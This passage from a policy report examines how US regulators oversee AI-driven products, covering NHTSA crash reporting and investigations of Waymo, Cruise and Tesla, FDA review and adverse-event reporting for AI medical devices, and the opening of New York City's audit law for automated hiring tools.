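The longer deadline does not always delay notice to the agency. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the formal report on January 28, according to NHTSA (2026). But Waymo chose to give early notice, and another company could have waited the full five days.

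The reports do help NHTSA find faults. In May 2026 the agency opened an evaluation of the developer Avride after reviewing the company's crash reports and footage of several incidents in Texas. Each crash involved changing lanes or responding to a vehicle in the lane ahead, a vehicle entering that lane, or an object partly blocking it. Several crashes of this kind suggest a fault in the software, though a single one could be bad luck.

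### Why the counts cannot rank companies

The number of crashes in the reports NHTSA publishes doesn't show which company is the most dangerous, because companies drive very different distances and the order does not collect their mileage. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Suppose Waymo had two reportable crashes in a week, and a smaller company had one crash in 100,000 miles. Waymo would have twice as many crashes, but the smaller company's crash rate would be ten times as high.

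Companies also differ in how many of their cars' crashes they learn about. A robotaxi operator monitors its own fleet, so it learns of almost every collision, even minor ones. A carmaker that sells cars to the public may learn of a crash only if the car sends back data or the owner complains. A company with better monitoring can therefore look less safe because it reports more crashes. The categories in the data have also been unreliable. NHTSA warns on its crash-data page that companies sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, and the reverse.

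Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three details of a crash confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account. An outsider would need all three to judge whether the software was at fault. In 2025 Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes, while Waymo disclosed its own.

Mileage figures would help, but they would not settle how safe the cars are. Industry reviews of about 7 million driverless miles found 85% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is good evidence about fairly common crashes. It says almost nothing about deaths, because American roads see only about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need

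3 ÷ (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the national one. At two million miles a week that takes about two and a half years, and the company will have changed its software many times by then. Robotaxis also drive only in selected areas, where the human death rate may differ from the national average.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but could not avoid her. It stopped with the woman underneath, then started moving and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and was pulling the car over.

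Cruise filed its first report the next day and a second on October 11. Both omitted the dragging, and Cruise did not describe it in a report until November 3. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement the two sides signed in September 2024, records the agency's position that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the first two reports.

NHTSA caught the omission because it had asked for the video, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). Cruise had supplied the recording on October 3, shortly before it filed the first report, but someone still had to watch it and compare it with the written account. The reporting form asks companies what data are available but does not require them to attach any. Without the video, NHTSA would have seen an ordinary secondary collision caused by a human driver and had little reason to suspect a dangerous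 fault in what the car did next.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless cars later that October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Newsday. The state's decision had a much bigger immediate effect than the federal fine of $1.5 million, which came almost a year later.

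The size of the fine probably depended partly on the legal maximum, which is now $27,874 per violation per day. The first report was incomplete for 31 days and the second for 23, and 54 days at that rate comes to about $1.5 million. The settlement doesn't explain the sum, and Cruise also had to correct four reports on less serious crashes. But if the fine was calculated roughly this way, a large company can hide a crucial fact for a month and face a fine it will barely notice. In a criminal case, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000.

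The other terms of the settlement were more useful than the fine. Every 90 days Cruise had to report its mileage by ZIP code, its material software updates, and its cars' traffic violations, including those no police officer had seen. It also had to disclose the measurements it used to decide whether its cars were safe enough to expand the service. NHTSA does not routinely get this information from other companies under the Standing General Order. The requirements were to last two years, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, so NHTSA had little chance to learn from them.

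### Waymo and the school buses

In every US state, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. The car hit nobody, so the reporting order did not apply. NHTSA learned of the incident from the news media and opened an investigation on October 17. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering so many miles.

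Waymo's engineers were already looking into the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form that a manufacturer files for a recall, gives the company's account. For some time, the software had included a feature that kept Waymo's cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After this change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting behind or beside a school bus was blocking the bus, and drove the car on to get out of its way.

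Testing either feature on its own might not have revealed the problem, because the old one was harmless until Waymo changed the new one. Waymo was well placed to find the cause because it had the records, the earlier versions of the software and the engineers who wrote it. On October 30 it decided on a repair, and it updated the affected cars between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. By then it knew of 12 citations (tickets or similar notices) linked to the fault, and no collisions.

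NHTSA sent its first detailed request for information on December 3, after the update. The letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), shows how much the agency can demand. NHTSA asked for video of every incident, the software version in each car, and a display of the car's planned path alongside the movements it had predicted for others. It also asked Waymo to explain the system's decisions and describe the role of remote assistance, the staff who help cars in difficulty from a distance. But it did not ask for a copy of the software that it could run itself. Its investigators could check Waymo's explanation against the records, but they could not test how the updated system responded to a simulated school bus.

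Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The update took nearly two weeks to reach every car, so some of these cars may not have had it yet. By the following November, this delay was no longer enough to explain the incidents. NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified had happened after November 17, 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations in all, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. In one of the Austin violations, a car drove on while a student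 was crossing the street.

These figures show that the update did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty software had been in wide use for about two months. If the agency's count covers eight months of school after the update, and the update halved the number of incidents per month, there would still be twice as many incidents after it as before. To judge the repair, investigators need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus in each period, which NHTSA asked Waymo to provide. Outsiders cannot do the calculation because the total number of incidents is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

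Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That may reflect a real improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if an officer or a camera on the bus catches the violation.

Some of the later incidents may also have a different cause. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) describes one in which a car in Austin stopped behind a bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. If the operator gave the car bad advice, Waymo would need to change the operator's training, the view on the operator's screen, or the rules on when a car may follow advice. The November update would not have corrected any of those. NHTSA's new inquiry will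 examine both the causes of the incidents and the adequacy of the repair.

A company can also reduce a danger before it understands the cause. After Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in 2026, the company restricted freeway driving. It began updating the software on June 16 and resumed freeway trips on June 25, according to NHTSA (2026). When it found that its cars might drive into floodwater on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it worked on a permanent repair. In 2025, the Austin school district had asked Waymo to take a similar precaution by keeping its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. This would have inconvenienced passengers, but it would have protected children during the months when nobody outside Waymo knew whether the repair worked.

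### Tesla

Responsibility is harder to assign when a human is supposed to supervise. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after several cars using it had hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier accidents. It eventually linked drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla's instructions told drivers to watch the road, so the company could blame them when they didn't. NHTSA held that the car did too little to keep them watching, and that a design that invites predictable misuse can be a defect.

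In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Four months later NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, because updated cars were still crashing. The agency had taken more than two years to get the first repair, and it would later face the same problem of an inadequate repair with Waymo.

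In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. The human driver remains responsible in these cars too. In March 2026 the NTSB blamed two fatal crashes on drivers relying too much on assistance systems, and urged NHTSA to regulate those systems.

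NHTSA has also scrutinized Tesla's reporting. In August 2025 it began an audit query, which examines whether a company has met its legal duties, because Tesla had filed some crash reports months late. Tesla said the delay was due to a fault in its data collection, which it had since fixed. A regulator that relies on a company's own systems will not learn of a crash those systems miss unless someone else reports it.

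The latest audit query concerns Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened its inquiry the same day, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Instead of using an exemption, Tesla certified that the vehicle complied with every applicable standard. NHTSA will examine the technical data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply to the Cybercab.

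The word "applicable" is important here. NHTSA had proposed only in June to remove the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, and comments were due by July 27. If the existing standard required a pedal, Tesla needed the new rule or an exemption. If Tesla could treat the requirement as not applicable to a car without a driver, other companies could do the same with other standards.

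In an earlier case, NHTSA began to review the robotaxi company Zoox in 2022, after Zoox had certified its own vehicle, which has no manual controls. The agency closed the review in 2025 and granted Zoox a temporary exemption, according to ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026). That exemption did not allow Zoox to charge for rides, so Zoox applied for a broader one. If Tesla's review took as long, the Cybercab's status would remain unclear for years while the company expands the service. Even a thorough audit of the certification would not show how well the Cybercab drives, because the standards do not cover driving performance.

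### Fewer people and slow investigations

NHTSA was slow to investigate defects before robotaxis became common. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) examined how the agency investigates defects. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that 26 of 27 investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019 missed the agency's own timeliness targets. Automotive Report's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes take too long* reported that documents were missing from 22 of 24 files, and that investigators had not followed the procedures for evaluating risk in any of the eight cases sampled from 2021.

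A 2015 audit had already criticised the agency's data analysis, staff numbers and training, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015). Most of these cases involved ordinary vehicle defects, which are easier to investigate than software that changes every few weeks.

The agency has since shrunk from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 active employees in January 2026, a fall of 30%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Its budget for the 2026 fiscal year was also lower than the year before. Press reports said the February 2025 dismissals fell heavily on the office for automation safety, a small team NHTSA set up in 2023 to provide expertise on self-driving technology. Losing a few specialists from a team that small can leave nobody who knows a particular system.

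The agency's workload has not shrunk to match. *Driving Into 2026*, a commentary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that NHTSA opened or upgraded more than 30 investigations of all kinds between January 2025 and the turn of the year. During 2026 it added the inquiries into Avride, the Cybercab and the Waymo repair. Opening a case takes much less work than finishing one, so this is weak evidence that the agency is coping, and the Waymo case suggests that it is not. Waymo found the cause and updated its cars within about two months of the first known incident, while NHTSA took almost a year after the recall was filed to begin a formal inquiry into whether the update had worked.

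### Lighter reporting and the rules to come

Early in the second Trump administration, people speculated publicly that NHTSA would abolish the reporting order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies had reasonable complaints about the order. A one-day deadline forces them to describe a crash before they understand it. Reports of trivial bumps, many of them the fault of other drivers, take staff time and make robotaxis look dangerous to people who only see the totals. Human drivers face no comparable duty, so there is no fair baseline for comparison. NHTSA partly agreed in 2025, when it kept the order but said it was "reducing unnecessary burdens".

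Safety advocates reply that lighter reporting is risky when nobody has approved the software beforehand. They argue that a company allowed to vouch for its own cars should at least have to tell the regulator what happens once they are on the road. They also distrust voluntary schemes. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a Biden-era proposal under which companies could have volunteered for closer federal oversight. Advocates had objected that a voluntary programme would not be comprehensive enough, and industry comments suggested that few companies would join, Covington reports.

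Both sides have a point, but what the order leaves out seems more important than the number of minor crash reports. Illegally passing a school bus is more dangerous than scraping a bollard, yet the company has to report only the scrape. Crash reports may also never show robotaxis getting in the way of fire engines and ambulances, a problem NHTSA told developers to solve in July 2026. NHTSA could drop more of the trivial crashes and ask instead for mileage, software updates and serious traffic violations, as it did in the Cruise settlement. Companies would still have work to do, but the agency would learn about near misses and could calculate crash rates per mile.

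No federal standard for how self-driving software drives is close to taking effect. NHTSA's four formal proposals on driverless cars in the first half of 2026 would all remove or adapt requirements written for human drivers, such as windscreen wipers and a visible gear position. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that the agency would also develop standards for "behavioral competencies" and tests of how automated cars perform. The agency would first ask for public comment and hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

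Other routes may not be faster. A UN body approved a global regulation for automated driving in June 2026 with American support, but the regulation has no force in the United States until NHTSA writes its own rule. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would direct the agency to develop safety regulations for automated vehicles. Even a legal deadline would not guarantee that the agency acts on time. Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 the agency had issued six, all late, according to the Congressional Research Service.

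## Medical devices that use AI and the US Food and Drug Administration

Unlike carmakers, companies that make medical devices usually need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell them in the United States. The FDA's list of authorised devices that use AI had 1,614 entries in September 2026 (Mesko, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 2026). About three quarters of them are for radiology (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026).

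The FDA also requires companies and hospitals to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and it publishes the reports. It can therefore catch errors either before or after a device is sold, but both methods work poorly for AI. Review before sale seldom requires a trial on patients. The reporting system dates from a time when devices were mostly hardware, which fails visibly. AI software often fails by being wrong slightly more often than it should, which a report about one patient cannot show.

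### Clearance by similarity

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices have been in the middle class and reached the market through a 510(k) notification. Of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list in July 2025, 1,195 (96%) had come through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the company must show its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, by comparing their intended use, technology and performance. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead go through de novo classification. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

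Comparing a new device with an earlier product saves a lot of work when a company makes a small change to a familiar machine. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because two programs with the same purpose may have learned from different data and may fail on different patients. The earlier product may not contain AI at all. Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University, made this point to Reuters for *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

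Companies test these products, often by running them on stored scans with known diagnoses. This can measure accuracy well if the scans resemble those the device will process in use, but it can't show whether doctors use the output sensibly or whether patients do better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients from the start of the study onward. Three devices had a study that measured outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. That is very few, even though not every product needs such a trial. Software that measures the size of an organ, for example, probably doesn't.

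### Updates agreed in advance

A company that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to file a new 510(k). That would be slow for software that the company wants to retrain several times a year. Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit authority in 2022 to accept a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the company intends to make and how it will assess each one. The agency published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

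Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, and expects to retrain it for new brands of scanner. Its plan could specify which scans it will test the new version on, how many strokes the software must find, and what the company will do if the software finds too few. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can release a new version that passes these tests without asking the FDA again. It would need a new review to make the software detect tumours as well.

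This lets companies repair errors faster, and FDA reviewers can examine the test before anyone knows the result. But the company runs the test, and the agency does not check each result before release. Frequent updates also make errors harder to diagnose later, because hospitals may be running different versions of a product under the same name.

### How an error reaches the public database, or doesn't

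The stroke software might be used to move urgent scans to the top of the radiologist's list. If it missed a stroke one night, the scan could wait two hours and the patient could be left disabled.

An injury gets reported only if somebody at the hospital connects it with the software. There is no error message, and a radiologist eventually reads every scan, so the delay may look like the result of a busy night or a staff oversight. If the hospital suspects the software, it must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report a death to the FDA as well. It doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, although doctors and patients can report anything voluntarily.

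The manufacturer then decides whether the event is reportable. It must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The deadline is 30 days, or five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The word "malfunction" is hard to apply to AI. If the company told the FDA that its software finds 90% of strokes, it expects the software to miss one in ten, and it may conclude that this miss was normal performance.

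If the company reports, it investigates, chooses codes for the type of problem and writes an account. The form has fields for details such as the model number and the serial or lot number, which would identify a faulty pump, but no dedicated field for the algorithm's version or the scan it was analysing. A careful company can describe both in the written account, but searching thousands of accounts for a pattern is hard. The FDA then publishes the report, without trade secrets or personal details, in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

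The codes are not much help in identifying AI errors either. According to openFDA, the FDA's public data service, "Computer Software Problem" appeared 11,850 times in reports on all devices that the agency received between late April and late August 2026. The code for problems that have no suitable code appeared 15,295 times. An AI misdiagnosis might also be recorded under incorrect results or readings, which had 156,996 entries, but so might a bad reading from a glucose meter.

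Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA therefore depends on companies to report problems with their own products, and they often report late. A study led by Everhart found that nearly a third of manufacturers' reports missed the deadline or lacked a usable date. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) says that an editorial published with the study called for active surveillance, in which researchers look for harm in routine health records instead of waiting for reports.

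For decades, the FDA also let some manufacturers file quarterly summary spreadsheets instead of individual reports. In 2019 it said it had ended the practice. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), which describes a new study in *The BMJ*, reports that the agency continued it through unpublished exemptions. In 57% of the summary reports, the company had identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% were wrongly marked as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. These figures cover medical devices in general, but anyone looking for AI errors has to use the same database.

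### What the reports on AI devices contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the first systematic assessment of MAUDE reports on AI devices. It matched 823 devices cleared through 510(k) to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. As with robotaxi crashes, these counts can't be used to identify the most dangerous product without figures on how much each product is used.

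Reports on AI devices lacked basic facts more often than reports on devices overall. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% of reports on all devices, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. None of the AI reports gave the location of the event, which is a serious gap because the software's accuracy can change from one hospital to the next.

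An event's category was also a poor guide to what had happened. The sample contained two deaths, both of users of the glucose monitor, and neither report contained any reason to blame the device. One injury involved a heart analysis that had wrongly come back negative, an error the manufacturer traced to a human analyst. Two reports about a remote patient monitoring system were filed as malfunctions without injury, but in both cases the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. A researcher who counted only deaths and injuries would have included cases with no apparent device fault and missed the failed alerts.

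### Errors that only show up across many patients

Better forms would not solve a deeper problem, which is that some errors can be seen only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That case alone does not show an error, because one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong.

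The same applies when accuracy falls. Suppose the stroke software found 90% of strokes when the FDA cleared it, and finds only 80% after a hospital changes its scanners. The number of missed strokes has doubled, yet each miss looks just like the ones that everybody expected. To notice the change, someone has to go through a series of confirmed strokes and check what the software made of each. In 100 strokes, the old rate would produce about 10 misses and the new one about 20. If the software had not changed, the chance of 20 or more misses would be

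P(X ≥ 20), where X ~ Binomial(100, 0.1), ≈ 0.002

so 100 confirmed strokes are enough to raise a justified alarm. If one scan in 20 shows a stroke, a hospital that scans 40 patients a week would need about a year to collect them. Fifty such hospitals could do it together in a week, but only if somebody collected their results.

A device's accuracy can fall when the mix of patients changes, or when the relationship between symptoms and disease differs in a new place. Software may also treat similar patients differently. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical skin cancer detector that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and so gives more false alarms for pale patients. They propose that manufacturers report every three months on major changes to training data and conditions of use, and on how well the device performs for different groups. That would address the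 right problem, but manufacturers can only report what they measure, and they often don't learn a patient's final diagnosis.

### Recalls

Recalls are another sign of how often AI devices go wrong. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls.

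Companies began 43% of these recalls within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. This figure measures how soon recalls happen, not how often companies recall AI devices, although Reuters described it as twice the recall rate. Recently cleared devices could inflate it because they have not been on sale long enough for a late recall. The study's survival estimates, which allow for that, still show many early recalls, with 3.4% of devices recalled within one year and 8.2% within five.

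Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. It is tempting to conclude that more testing before sale would prevent recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, give reason for caution. They examined 903 devices authorised by August 2024, of which companies had recalled 43, typically after about 15 months:

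| Group of devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No such study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Hardware makes a larger difference to the risk of recall than clinical studies do. A scanner that contains AI can be recalled because of a loose cable, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this. When Ren and colleagues analysed all the factors together, missing information about studies raised the estimated risk of recall by only 39%, and the data were also compatible with a small reduction. The 43 recalls are too few to show much about what causes them.

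Ren and colleagues' data do show that the reports give little warning. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice in the 18 European countries they searched. They may have missed some matches because product names differed. Even so, companies must have learned of many of these faults in other ways, such as through their own tests or customers' complaints.

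AI devices may also be safer than the average device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for other 510(k) devices. A lower rate of problems is plausible because software on its own can't break inside a patient, but poor detection would produce the same low numbers.

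### Sinus surgery and the question of cause

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the software in 2021, after the system had been on sale for about three years. Until then the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By late 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, according to Reuters. At least ten people had been injured, and most of these reports alleged that the system had shown the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both have sued.

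Reports rose roughly ninefold, from eight in three years (fewer than three a year) to 100 in four years (25 a year). Something other than the AI could explain the increase. Surgeons may have used the system far more often, which nobody can check without sales or usage figures. Acclarent may have reported more diligently, or several people may have reported the same event. The 2021 update may also have introduced a software fault unrelated to machine learning.

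Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. It says the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use". This is a fair description of MAUDE's limits, but the reports are still a good reason to investigate. An investigator would want to know how many operations took place before and after the update and which software version each one used, and would want recordings that compare the position on the screen with the patient's scans. The FDA can ask a manufacturer for more information about a reported event and can inspect its premises. It is unknown whether the FDA did so here, because the government does not discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters.

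Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, on devices from the FDA's AI list. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The true number of AI errors could be lower than 115, since some of those reports must describe ordinary bugs, or higher, since the person filing a report may not realise that software was involved.

Sixteen reports alleged that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one of these events. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying data, but declined to explain each case fully. Medtronic may well be right, but outsiders cannot check, and the FDA could do so only with staff who understand the algorithm.

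### The FDA's specialists and the fees that pay for reviews

From about 2021, the FDA hired AI scientists into a research unit, the Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability, which advised reviewers on whether a product was safe. The scientists tested the products' AI models in many clinical situations to try to make them fail, and checked whether performance got worse over time. The unit had about 40 of these scientists by early 2025. About 15 then left, through layoffs or by choice, during the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff.

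These figures come from current and former employees who spoke to Reuters. Two former employees said the workload had nearly doubled for some reviewers. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting AI experts. The agency had struggled to attract these scientists in the first place because private companies paid more.

Unlike NHTSA, the FDA gets part of its funding for this work from the companies it regulates. They pay a fee with each application and another every year to register their premises. In fiscal year 2025, the standard fee was $24,335 for a 510(k) and $540,783 for full premarket approval. Every five years, the agency and the industry negotiate the fees and targets for how quickly the FDA will decide on applications, and Congress then writes the fees into law.

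Income from fees grows with the number of applications, which helps as AI products multiply. But most of it pays for reviews before sale, and the targets reward speed. The fee negotiations can also weaken oversight after sale. In a draft of the agreement that took effect in 2017, the FDA promised to accept summarised reports from the makers of most devices, according to Citeline's *MDR Reporting*. Of the 903 AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 552 were eligible to report malfunctions in summary form. The fees also did not prevent the FDA from losing AI scientists in 2025.

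### How much the FDA should review

A 2016 law put most wellness apps outside the FDA's authority, along with some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on both. For example, it no longer intends to enforce device rules against certain software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate. This frees reviewers for riskier products. But makers of software that is not legally a device have no duty to report injuries, so narrowing review also reduces the information in MAUDE.

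The main argument for lighter review is that delay can harm patients. If software can find strokes that tired doctors miss, some patients' strokes will be missed until it is cleared, and nobody will file a report about them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. Others think existing law is flexible enough. The FDA can already exempt types of moderate-risk device from premarket notification, and it has considered doing so for several kinds of AI radiology software.

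Critics answer that the evidence of safety is too limited to justify less scrutiny. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA either require prospective testing or grant clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. The second option seems better because it would let a promising product reach patients early and give its maker a strong reason to measure what happens next.

The FDA is now considering a similar exchange for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. By September 2026, it had authorised no device that uses this technology. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has proposed this trade for other devices before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. In the discussion paper, the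 FDA also raises the idea of master files for the general models on which such devices run. A model's developer could then give the FDA confidential information without sharing it with the device maker, which would help when the fault lies with a supplier.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the FDA's priorities for guidance in fiscal year 2027.

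The monitoring methods in the paper would catch different errors. If a company regularly reruns its software on a fixed set of test cases, it will notice when an update has made the software worse, but not when a hospital has new scanners or different patients, because the test cases stay the same. Clinicians who review a sample of real cases could notice those changes, but the reviews take up their time. The FDA may need new powers to require either kind of monitoring. Congress has ordered the agency to report which powers it lacks for overseeing AI devices once they are in use.

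## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

Bias in a hiring tool, like falling accuracy in a medical device, is visible only when results for many people are compared. An applicant can't tell from a single rejection whether the software treats women worse than men. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, tried to address this by requiring employers to commission a yearly statistical check and publish the results. It was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The check misses many kinds of error, but enforcement was the bigger problem. The city agency in charge mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in two years.

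### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or rank people who apply for a job or a promotion. It applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that it covers only employers that rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% is therefore outside the law, but would be covered if the weights were reversed.

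The job must also have a link to the city. According to the department's slides for auditors, *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, qualifying jobs include those located in the city and fully remote jobs at companies whose only office is there.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. Ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because a candidate has a disability.

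Fines range from $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023), and they can accumulate daily. At the top rate, one violation that lasted a year would cost $547,500. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not define whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so an employer can't easily work out how much it could be fined.

All these duties fall on employers, although most lease the software from a vendor. Usually neither the employer nor its auditor has direct access to the vendor's model or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying the claims of AI agents, adds that an auditor of an opaque tool has to reconstruct each candidate's score from logs, which is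 possible only if someone kept them.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure starts with the selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool advances 100 of the men (50%) and 60 of the women (30%). The impact ratio for women is

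0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6

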